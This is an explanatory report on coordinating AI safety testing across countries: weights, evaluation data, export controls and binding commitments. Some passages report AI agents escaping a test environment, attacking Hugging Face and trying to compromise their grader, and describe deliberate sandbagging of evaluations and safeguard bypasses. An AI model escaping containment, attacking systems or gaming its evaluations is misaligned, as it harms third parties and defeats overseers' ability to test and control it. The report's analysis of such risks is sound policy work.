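# Coordinating AI safety across jurisdictions without transferring weights or evaluation data

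## What has to be agreed across borders, and what has to stay at home?

International coordination on AI safety means that governments and AI developers in different countries make safety promises to one another and check that those promises are kept. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, but people almost everywhere use them. A government with no such company still has reason to care how dangerous a new model is before it reaches the country's banks and hospitals. The most direct evidence would be the model itself and the test run on it, but whoever holds either one usually won't share it.

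### Weights, evaluations and safeguards

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training software adjusts repeatedly until the model gives good answers. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto specialised chips and feeds in a question or instruction, called a prompt, and the chips compute an answer. The developer can keep the file on machines it controls and offer access from anywhere through an interface, or API, that lets other people's programs send prompts and receive answers. Someone with a copy of the file can also run the model unobserved, study how it works inside, or train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and no one can recall the copy.

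Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes testing easy because an institute can download them and run the model in its own building. Testing is harder when the developer keeps the weights private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading companies, calls such models closed-weight.

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) define safety evaluations as empirical assessments of how AI systems behave and what they can do in areas of risk such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse. Many consist of a set of tasks, a rule for grading the answers, and a score. The tasks, grading rules and recorded answers make up the evaluation data.

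Safeguards are protections meant to keep a model behaving as its developer intends, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests or filters that block dangerous answers. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the country's testers had examined was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do therefore ask for a version with the safeguards reduced or removed.

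A safety threshold ties a test result to an action. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, several companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, which state what protective measures a company will take once its models reach a given level of capability. The thresholds in these frameworks are public promises, and it is harder to make such a promise to a particular partner in another country who wants to check it.

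### Who does the testing

Two government bodies have done much of the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the first big AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. By August 2026 it had evaluated more than 30 leading models, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute. It was also the only non-American body to get access to Claude Mythos when Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release. The US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a government statement from May 2026, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and confirmed that developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards.

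CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, it has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. AP also reports that it has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. A foreign government that had planned to rely on those reports would now have to assess those systems' safety itself.

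Both bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance on how to run evaluations, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China has set up its own institute but is not a member.

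### A promise between A and B

Suppose a developer in country A (the host country, where the weights are stored) makes an agreement with a testing institute in country B (the overseas partner). The developer promises not to release any model that solves more than 20 of the institute's 100 private cyber tasks until the model's safeguards have passed a second test. The first test measures ability, so it needs the model with its safeguards off. The second measures whether the safeguards hold when skilled people try to get round them. A model that solves 60 tasks could still be released if its safeguards passed the second test.

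AISI runs a real suite of cyber tasks, and its results show how soon such a promise would take effect. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of task a model could complete on its own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. At that pace, if a model falls just short of 20 tasks, a successor will probably cross the threshold within the year. B will therefore have to test repeatedly, using questions that must stay secret throughout.

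The threshold of 20 is also less exact than it looks. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, which is the range of scores to expect if testers repeated the exercise with similar questions. The same calculation for 20 out of 100 gives roughly 13% to 29%. A model that solves 18 tasks and one that solves 23 may therefore be equally capable, though only one of them triggers the second test. Both sides can accept this imprecision if they use the threshold to decide when to run the second test and not to measure how dangerous a model is.

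They do need to agree in advance on how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, and how much text it may produce while working. Agreeing to "20 of 100" means little without also agreeing on a text cap, because the cap can decide the result. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that lifting the cap in AISI's cyber tests would have raised success rates so much that the researchers could no longer have reliably estimated the length of task a model can manage.

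### Secrecy on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, use sets to describe the central difficulty. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. If the two overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let $P_E$ be the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and $R_M$ the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. If these overlap too, the privacy problem is mutual, and solving one half can make the other half worse.

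A developer has reasons to keep many things private, starting with the weights, which cost at least tens of millions of dollars to produce and which a thief could misuse. Details of the model's design and training methods would help competitors. Training data may include personal or copyrighted material that the developer would rather not discuss. A detailed account of the safeguards would help people defeat them. But an evaluator could use nearly all of this information. Evaluators can run stronger tests with access to the model's inner workings than with questions and answers alone, and they can use the training data to check whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or had seen something like it before.

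The tester has fewer secrets, but they are just as easy to spoil. If the test questions end up in training data, later models will have seen them before being tested. This often happens by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, since a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain a working attack.

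Developers could also game tests deliberately. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that detected the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. AI developers would not need detection software, because they usually know when a test is taking place and control the system throughout.

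Developers rarely need to see the test questions, but they do want assurance that a tester with special access is staying within the agreed limits. The obvious way to check is to watch the tester's queries, which contain the questions. When an institute tests through the developer's API, the developer can watch all of them. Some developers offer to keep no records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. As a precaution, the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

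The tester could avoid all this by running the model on its own machines, but then the developer would have to part with the weights. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received a leading developer's weights in readable form for the purpose of keeping a benchmark secret. (Their own pilot put a Google model and a private question set together inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's operator.)

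Governments face the same conflict on a larger scale. Harack, Trager and colleagues call it the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state believes that the openness that would prove its compliance would also make it less safe.

### What can travel

Jurisdictions A and B can send each other substitutes for weights and evaluation data, but each substitute still requires the recipient to take something on trust.

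| What stays at home | What can cross instead | What the recipient must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in A | Prompts and answers over a network | That the model answering is the one the developer will release |
| Test set, in B | Scores, an account of how B built the tasks, a few invented samples | That B graded correctly |
| Source code and training methods, in A | Signed statements and written reports | That they are true and complete |
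| Details of unpatched vulnerabilities, with whoever found them | A warning that a flaw exists and how serious it is | That somebody is fixing it |

B can also send people to A to inspect what cannot leave. Some developers already have embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. But visitors take home what they learn, and export law can treat showing someone a technology as exporting it.

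The table's columns are not fully separate. A prompt that crosses from B to A may be one of B's hundred tasks. Answers can also reveal something about the model. Testers get more precise results if the developer discloses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, but an outsider can work out parts of the model's design from those probabilities. Publishing a method for defeating a model's safeguards would show people how to misuse the model, yet the developer needs the full method to repair the fault. ISED accepts that testers may send it securely to developers and to trusted government institutes.

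A model's test score is sensitive before release. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts what the two institutes hold into three groups. They can share testing standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident with the whole network by default. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, and results that would be passed on only after a model's release. Pre-release results belong in the most guarded group, together with the weights, because they could help rivals and because companies might stop cooperating with an institute that shared them. Thurnherr does leave room for sharing such material with a single trusted ally. But the institute in B needs the score before release and would be unwise to assume that its counterpart in A will share it, so it has to run the test itself or have a firm agreement with A to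 see the result.

### What B has to know

B's institute can rely on the promise only if it knows that the test was fair, that the right model was tested, that the developer is still keeping the promise, and what happens if the developer breaks it.

A test is fair if the model has not seen the tasks before and is working at full capability, with its safeguards off and the agreed tools available. Fairness also matters to the developer, which cannot see the tasks. If B reports 21 tasks solved instead of 20, a product launch may depend on one answer that only B has graded.

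B also needs to confirm that it tested the right model, because over a network it sees only the model's answers. A developer could present one version for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it may have a commercial motive to do so, since the version that does best in testing may not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that discloses nothing about the model. This makes a swap easier to describe but doesn't prevent one. B would also need proof that the identifier belongs to the weights in use. One option is a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights file that changes whenever the file does.

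Even a perfect test covers a model only as it was on the day of the test, and developers retrain their models, attach new tools to them and adjust the safeguards. The promise also covers any model, including those the developer never shows to B, and evidence about the models B has seen cannot establish whether others exist. How much the promise covers depends on what counts as release. A promise limited to release would not have covered a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's new cybersecurity models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

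CEPA notes that AISI has no power to impose decisions on companies or governments. If testing depends on a voluntary agreement, a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away. If the developer in A breaches the agreement by putting an untested model on the market, the institute in B should know beforehand whether it can go to court, ask A's government to step in, have the model kept out of B's market, or only publish what it found.

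## Why do weights and test data stay in one country?

The institute in B could check much of the developer's promise if it had the weights on its own machines. Export law is one reason it usually can't get them, though the law is more uneven than people tend to assume. The United States has written one general rule on exporting closed weights and has never enforced it. Yet for 18 days in June 2026, it required a licence before any foreigner could even use two particular American models.

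### The American rule on weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports with both civil and military uses, published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, developers would have needed a licence to send the weights of their largest closed models, those trained with at least $10^{26}$ computational operations, to any other country. BIS would normally have granted licences for a list of close allies, including the UK, Japan and Canada, and refused them for everyone else. Kenya and Singapore were not on the list, although both are founding members of the international testing network.

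The rule exempted models with public weights. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced public model, so the threshold would have risen as public models grew. A developer that trained a model abroad on advanced chips under US control could also have needed an American licence to export its weights.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration withdrew the rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), enforcement officers had been told not to apply it, and a formal repeal would follow. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that the repeal had not yet appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations. In practice, the withdrawal left American developers with no general licence requirement specific to weights, but Commerce can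 still impose a requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

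Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans. It explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address may suggest a user's location, but not their nationality. Anthropic's account mentions no exception for allied governments, although AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

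The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the view of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison. Commerce's letter contained no technical details.

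On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos the same day. Meanwhile, the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

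Allies had no say in any of this. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden loss had weakened their cyber capabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). So there was no formal step at which the State Department, for example, could have pointed out that an allied institute was in the middle of a test. An institute in B that depends on remote access has to plan for losing it within an afternoon.

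### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when people use a model over a network, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users.

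It is much harder to classify the use of a model as an export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, exporting means sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. A user in B sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat the exchange as a release. Commerce could answer that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers (distillation). The essay replies that engineers can also, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulation still excludes finished programs from its rule on releases to foreigners.

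BIS's own past opinions also weaken the legal case for the order. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that Congress has been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. Congress would have little need for the bill if BIS already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23, but Commerce lifted the order a week later. The precedent remains, though its legal basis looks weak, so a developer in A that plans to give B's testers special access would be wise to ask BIS first.

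### What happens when a foreigner visits the laboratory

B could avoid the network by sending someone to A. In the US this brings in the deemed-export rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, guidance from before 2013 that the agency still posts, and the regulations themselves suggest working through the rule in this order:

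1. Is the material "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some item? Published information doesn't count.
2. Will the visitor actually receive it? BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers inspection that reveals technology or source code, and also spoken or written exchanges. Walking past a row of servers probably reveals nothing, but an engineer explaining a training method at a whiteboard may release a good deal.
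3. Is the visitor a foreign person? US citizens, green card holders and people with refugee or asylum status are not. Tourists, students, visiting researchers and diplomats are.
4. Which country does the visitor count as belonging to? The most recent citizenship or permanent residency decides. An Indian citizen with permanent residency in the UK counts as British for this purpose, even while in California.
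5. Would the developer need a licence to send the same technology to that country? If so, and if no exception applies, it needs one before showing the visitor.

Two testers from the same institute can therefore get different answers. One may have been born in B, and the other may have moved there recently and still count as a national of a country under tighter controls. The employer can matter too. If a visitor is on leave from an organisation on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, BIS treats whatever the visitor learns as going to that organisation.

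A developer can usually show its work to a visitor from an allied country, because little of what it might show would need a licence for that country. For two models, the June order changed the answer to the fifth question to "yes" for every country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own researchers, some of whom, Rozenshtein points out, might have been the people best able to fix the flaw.

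BIS says it reviews foreign employees because nothing passes on sensitive know-how better than working side by side in a laboratory. A tester would want to visit for the same reason. Companies that handle controlled technology manage the risk with a technology control plan, which includes screening staff, securing buildings and computers, and training. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends that AI developers also log all use of internal models. If B's tester used such a model, the log would contain B's secret questions, so the two sides would have to agree on who may read it.

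### When answers and test records are controlled

A model's answers can be subject to export controls even when the model is not. US law defines controlled technical information by its content, so a usable design for a missile guidance system has the same legal status whether an engineer or a model wrote it. In a test described in Just Security, the Law Reform Institute questioned models from four leading US developers without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that an expert judged likely to fall under the US arms regulations. Nobody built anything to check the answers, so the test does not show whether they were correct.

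The article argues that the developer would probably be the exporter in such a case, and that a user's trickery would not automatically excuse it. It also argues that developers probably can't rely on the exemption for published information, since an answer written for one person isn't a publication.

No such rule exists for evaluation records as a class, so B has to look at what each record contains. A score of 18 out of 100 helps nobody build anything, so it is probably not "technology", and BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes information that falls outside that definition. The full record of a model writing a working attack could well be controlled, and so could a tester's detailed notes on how the developer trained the model.

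BIS also exempts the results of fundamental research, but only if researchers would ordinarily publish them and have accepted no restrictions on the work for commercial or security reasons. Testers who sign a confidentiality agreement to get access will often lose this exemption, even though it seems to suit a testing institute.

US export rules can also restrict the institute's own test questions, because the rules apply to everything in the United States, wherever it came from. If B's cyber tasks contain controlled technology and B loads them onto a developer's machines there, B may need American permission to send them home again. B should therefore keep the master copy at home.

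Encryption solves part of the problem. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately store it in certain countries, including China. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted copy of its weights on a server in B, but the institute could not use it, because handing over the key would be a release. The regulation does not mention secure enclaves, which would have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a developer would need a ruling before using one in B.

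### China's draft list and its data laws

If A is China, the rules are newer and in one respect clearer. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Deployment here means putting a working model on computers abroad. The draft therefore exempts remote access, which Commerce tried to license in June.

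Under the draft, B's institute could run its 100 tasks on a restricted Chinese model over a network, but the developer would need a licence to install the model in B. It is less clear how the draft would apply if the developer gave only a foreign government's testers access to a version with the safeguards off. Technology already public is exempt, so B could keep downloading and testing the many Chinese models with published weights. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

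China's data laws are a separate barrier and may block the transfer of records even where the model itself is accessible. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. A testing institute with no power to punish anyone probably doesn't count as either, but a foreign regulator investigating a breach might. Companies also need a government security review before they send abroad "important data" (a category the authorities define) or personal information about very large numbers of people. A model's answers to invented cyber tasks are unlikely to fall into either category, but logs of how real users have tried to misuse the model might, and B would want those logs to judge whether the safeguards work outside a test.

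### What a leak would do

Even if every government dropped these rules, developers would still have reason to keep their weights at home. In the June episode, Anthropic could switch off two models worldwide within hours, and later put a new filter in front of one of them, because the only working copies were on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Neither step would have affected a copy held by someone else. Fable and Mythos also share an underlying model, and the filters are separate programs. Anyone who copied Fable's weights could have run them without the filters, which would have removed much of the difference between the public version and the restricted one.

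Copying the weights to B's institute adds risk even if the institute is entirely trustworthy. With each extra copy, thieves have another building to break into and another set of staff to bribe, and the developer can't inspect the institute's security every day. If someone steals the weights, the harm will spread beyond B.

Leaked test questions can push a score up or down. Suppose 30 of B's 100 cyber tasks accidentally end up in training data. A model that can really solve 15% of such tasks, but has memorised those 30, will score about 40 and trigger the second test unnecessarily. A deliberate leak is worse. The developer in A wants a low score so that it can release the model sooner. If its model can really solve 40% of the tasks, but the developer has secretly trained it to fail 60 of them, the model will solve about 16 of the other 40 and stay under the threshold of 20. B would see a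 safe result and have no reason to investigate further.

B can write new tasks once it discovers a leak, but that takes skilled people a long time, and scores on the new tasks won't be directly comparable with those of earlier models. The institute also loses its record of how fast abilities are growing, which it needs to decide how often to test.

Even a description of hazardous test questions can reveal too much. The Law Reform Institute has not disclosed which weapons categories it tested, because the list would show people where to look. A task may also be classified if B's intelligence agencies helped to write it. The American exemption for encrypted files does not cover classified technology, and a developer's engineers would normally need security clearance to see such a task. An institute can withhold this material and use the rest abroad, but the withheld tasks may be the most useful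 for assessing the worst a model can do.

### Security or advantage?

Sceptics suspect that much of this secrecy is justified as security but actually protects profits or one country's lead. They have some evidence. When BIS announced chip controls and the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said one aim of the controls was to maintain American "global AI dominance". When Commerce began to ease the June order, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos were American. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were its only concern.

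But the order worked badly as a way to gain an advantage. Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai responded by releasing a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware. Japan's Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

One way to test whether secrecy is justified is to check what is already public. The Diffusion Rule applied this test when it exempted closed models trained with less compute than the best public one. If anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping the closed one secret mostly protects the owner's income. That may be legitimate, but it gives B no reason to accept weaker evidence about safety. The test needs care, because training compute is only a rough guide to ability, and a model that is ordinary in most respects may still be unusually good at writing attacks. The security argument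 is strong for models more capable than the best public ones, even if the developer also profits from secrecy.

The developer's reason for withholding something affects what B can ask for. A confidentiality agreement can do much to protect a trade secret, since a testing institute does not sell models and has little use for a developer's methods, but no agreement can bring back stolen weights. B should make the developer state which kind of harm it fears for each item, and press hardest for the items it withholds because of competition.

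The institute should expect the same question about its own secrets, because hiding the tasks also keeps outsiders from noticing badly written tasks or grading mistakes. B could let a second institute that the developer trusts review the live tasks, and could publish tasks it no longer uses if they are safe to publish.

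## What makes a safety promise binding across a border?

Because the institute in B has to rely partly on the developer's word, it needs a promise that binds. For this purpose a promise is binding if it passes four tests:

- It states a duty clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer has kept it.
- Somebody is entitled to demand performance.
- The two sides have a way to establish a breach.
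- A breach has a consequence that the developer would rather avoid.

Lawyers usually use "binding" more narrowly, for a promise that a court or tribunal will enforce. The wider definition suits B better, because an enforceable promise is of little use if nobody can detect a breach.

### Five legal forms

B could accept the promise about its 100 cyber tasks in any of five forms. The duty could be worded the same way in all five, but the forms differ on the other three tests.

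| Form | Who can demand performance | How B would establish a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that the company publishes | Nobody in B | News reports, whistleblowers, the company's own reports | Embarrassment |
| Non-binding memorandum with the institute | The institute can ask but can't sue | The institute's own tests, while it has access | The institute stops cooperating or goes public |
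| Contract with the institute | The institute | The procedure in the contract, then a court or tribunal | Money, or an order to withdraw the model |
| Condition on a purchase or licence | The buyer or licensing authority | Whatever proof the condition requires | B withholds the money or the permission |
| Treaty between A and B | B's government, against A's government | Reports or inspections under the treaty | B suspends its own obligations, or goes to a tribunal if both states accepted one |

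A published policy is weak because the company can rewrite it, possibly just before it would have delayed a launch. A law can partly fix this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. That gives a claim to California but not to B. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. An institute abroad could easily end up relying on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which no court will enforce.

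A memorandum at least gives the institute access to the model, so it can gather its own evidence. But the institute bears most of the penalty when the developer breaches it. If the developer ignores a bad result and the institute withdraws in response, the institute loses that access and the developer loses a free tester.

A contract solves that problem, but the damages for breaking it would usually be small. Courts normally award what the injured party lost, and a testing institute loses almost no money when a developer releases an untested model. The contract therefore has to either set a sum in advance, at a level a court would not strike down as a punishment, or let the institute ask for an order stopping the release. B should also prefer arbitration to its own courts. A's courts may refuse to enforce a judgment from B, but more than 170 countries, including the US, the UK and China,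 have agreed under the 1958 New York Convention to enforce arbitration awards made abroad, with limited exceptions.

With a purchase condition, B doesn't need a foreign court at all. If B's health ministry wants the model for its hospitals, it can refuse to pay until the institute confirms that the safeguards passed. The limits are that the condition covers only what B buys, and that a small country's custom may not be worth a delayed launch. (A law can put similar conditions on everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's AI Act does.)

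A treaty is the only one of the five that binds A's government. Under the law of treaties, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach, which would matter a lot if A issued another order like the one of June 2026. But the developer is not a party to a treaty, so A would have to pass a law requiring the developer to comply.

Negotiators would also struggle to define the duty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and finds that most would regulate models above a threshold of training computation, ranging from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. Some researchers cited in the paper want governments to revise the threshold every couple of months, which is impossible if each change needs ratification. The paper proposes a treaty that sets a threshold and lets a network of testing institutes order a pause when they find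 the risk unacceptable. This is more flexible, but states would have to give real power to a foreign body, and none has agreed to do so.

The review also contains a warning about proving a breach in any of the five forms. AISI has said that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A model that does well on a test of dangerous knowledge isn't necessarily dangerous either, since answering biology questions doesn't show that it can help a novice build a weapon. If the developer promised not to release a "dangerous" model, the two sides could argue for years about what that word means. A tribunal can apply a cruder standard, such as "more than 20 of 100 tasks".

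### What developers have signed so far

In the Seoul pledges of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess their most advanced models for potential harms and to set thresholds at which those harms would be "intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce the risk enough, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. As written, this goes further than the promise to B, because it covers development as well as release. But each company chose its own thresholds, and could keep its promise by setting them too high for any model to reach. Nobody outside the company was entitled to decide that a model had crossed a threshold, and the companies agreed to no penalty.

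Three months later, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the American institute that is now CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set terms for the institute to receive major new models before and after release and to do joint research on risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, which gave an overseas partner at least an indirect role. The announcement mentions no duty to hold back a model that does badly. CAISI signed further agreements in May 2026, and AISI also tests by agreement. Under these arrangements, the developer decides how to act on the evidence from testing.

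Outsiders can't always read the terms of a safety promise. On September 9, 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the US government reviews frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) calls the process confidential. If a developer tells B that it has already satisfied the American government, B cannot know what that involved.

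On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company undertakes to:

1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with controls against cyber, biological and chemical misuse and against models hacking into systems by themselves;
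2. empower an internal team to check that those controls work;
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. give a committee of independent directors the job of receiving the reports and making sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord offers better proof than the Seoul promise because an outsider examines the controls. But the outsider reports to the company's own board, and the accord entitles nobody else to act on the findings. It contains no test score or other figure that would trigger a delay. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord as not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories left open whether the steps might later become law. In the meantime, B could ask by contract for a copy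 of the auditor's findings. The developer has already promised to pay for the audit, so sharing the findings would add little expense, though it would mean giving up some secrecy.

Of these texts, the November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closest to a promise across borders. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the duties. Developers are to disclose their models' known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories will publish non-sensitive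 test results in a standard format in one public repository. Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

That account does not specify which experts get access, when, or to which version of a model. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that voluntary promises without regulators to follow up on them had failed before (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). He is probably right about the text as it stands. Still, the repository would make a missing test easier to notice, and rules on cross-border harm could eventually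 impose penalties for one. B can also copy the Call's wording into a contract, and a company that publicly signed the Call would find that wording awkward to refuse.

### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out a longer sequence of promises, some of which his company can make alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued in September that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped and tried to compromise the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

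Anthropic promised on its own to give embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other developers. He called such access the key to verifying any promise about pace. Under the four tests, it provides a way to establish a breach, but the promise doesn't entitle anyone to demand access if Anthropic changes its mind. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with making the same commitment but finds that neither company has yet given evaluators everything an employee would see.

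The next step would require developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In an example from Holland & Knight, they might agree that a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate must pass named alignment checks before anyone develops it further or deploys it. This closely resembles the promise to B, except that competitors would make it to one another. Amodei also raised the possibility of limiting training computation and the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this would need government support to be legal.

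In the last step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side could verify compliance. In practice this mainly means the US and China, which have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a US law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and govern the overall pace. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken voluntary steps in this direction, which it hoped to formalise over time. Because those steps are still voluntary, B should treat them as information about Anthropic's intentions.

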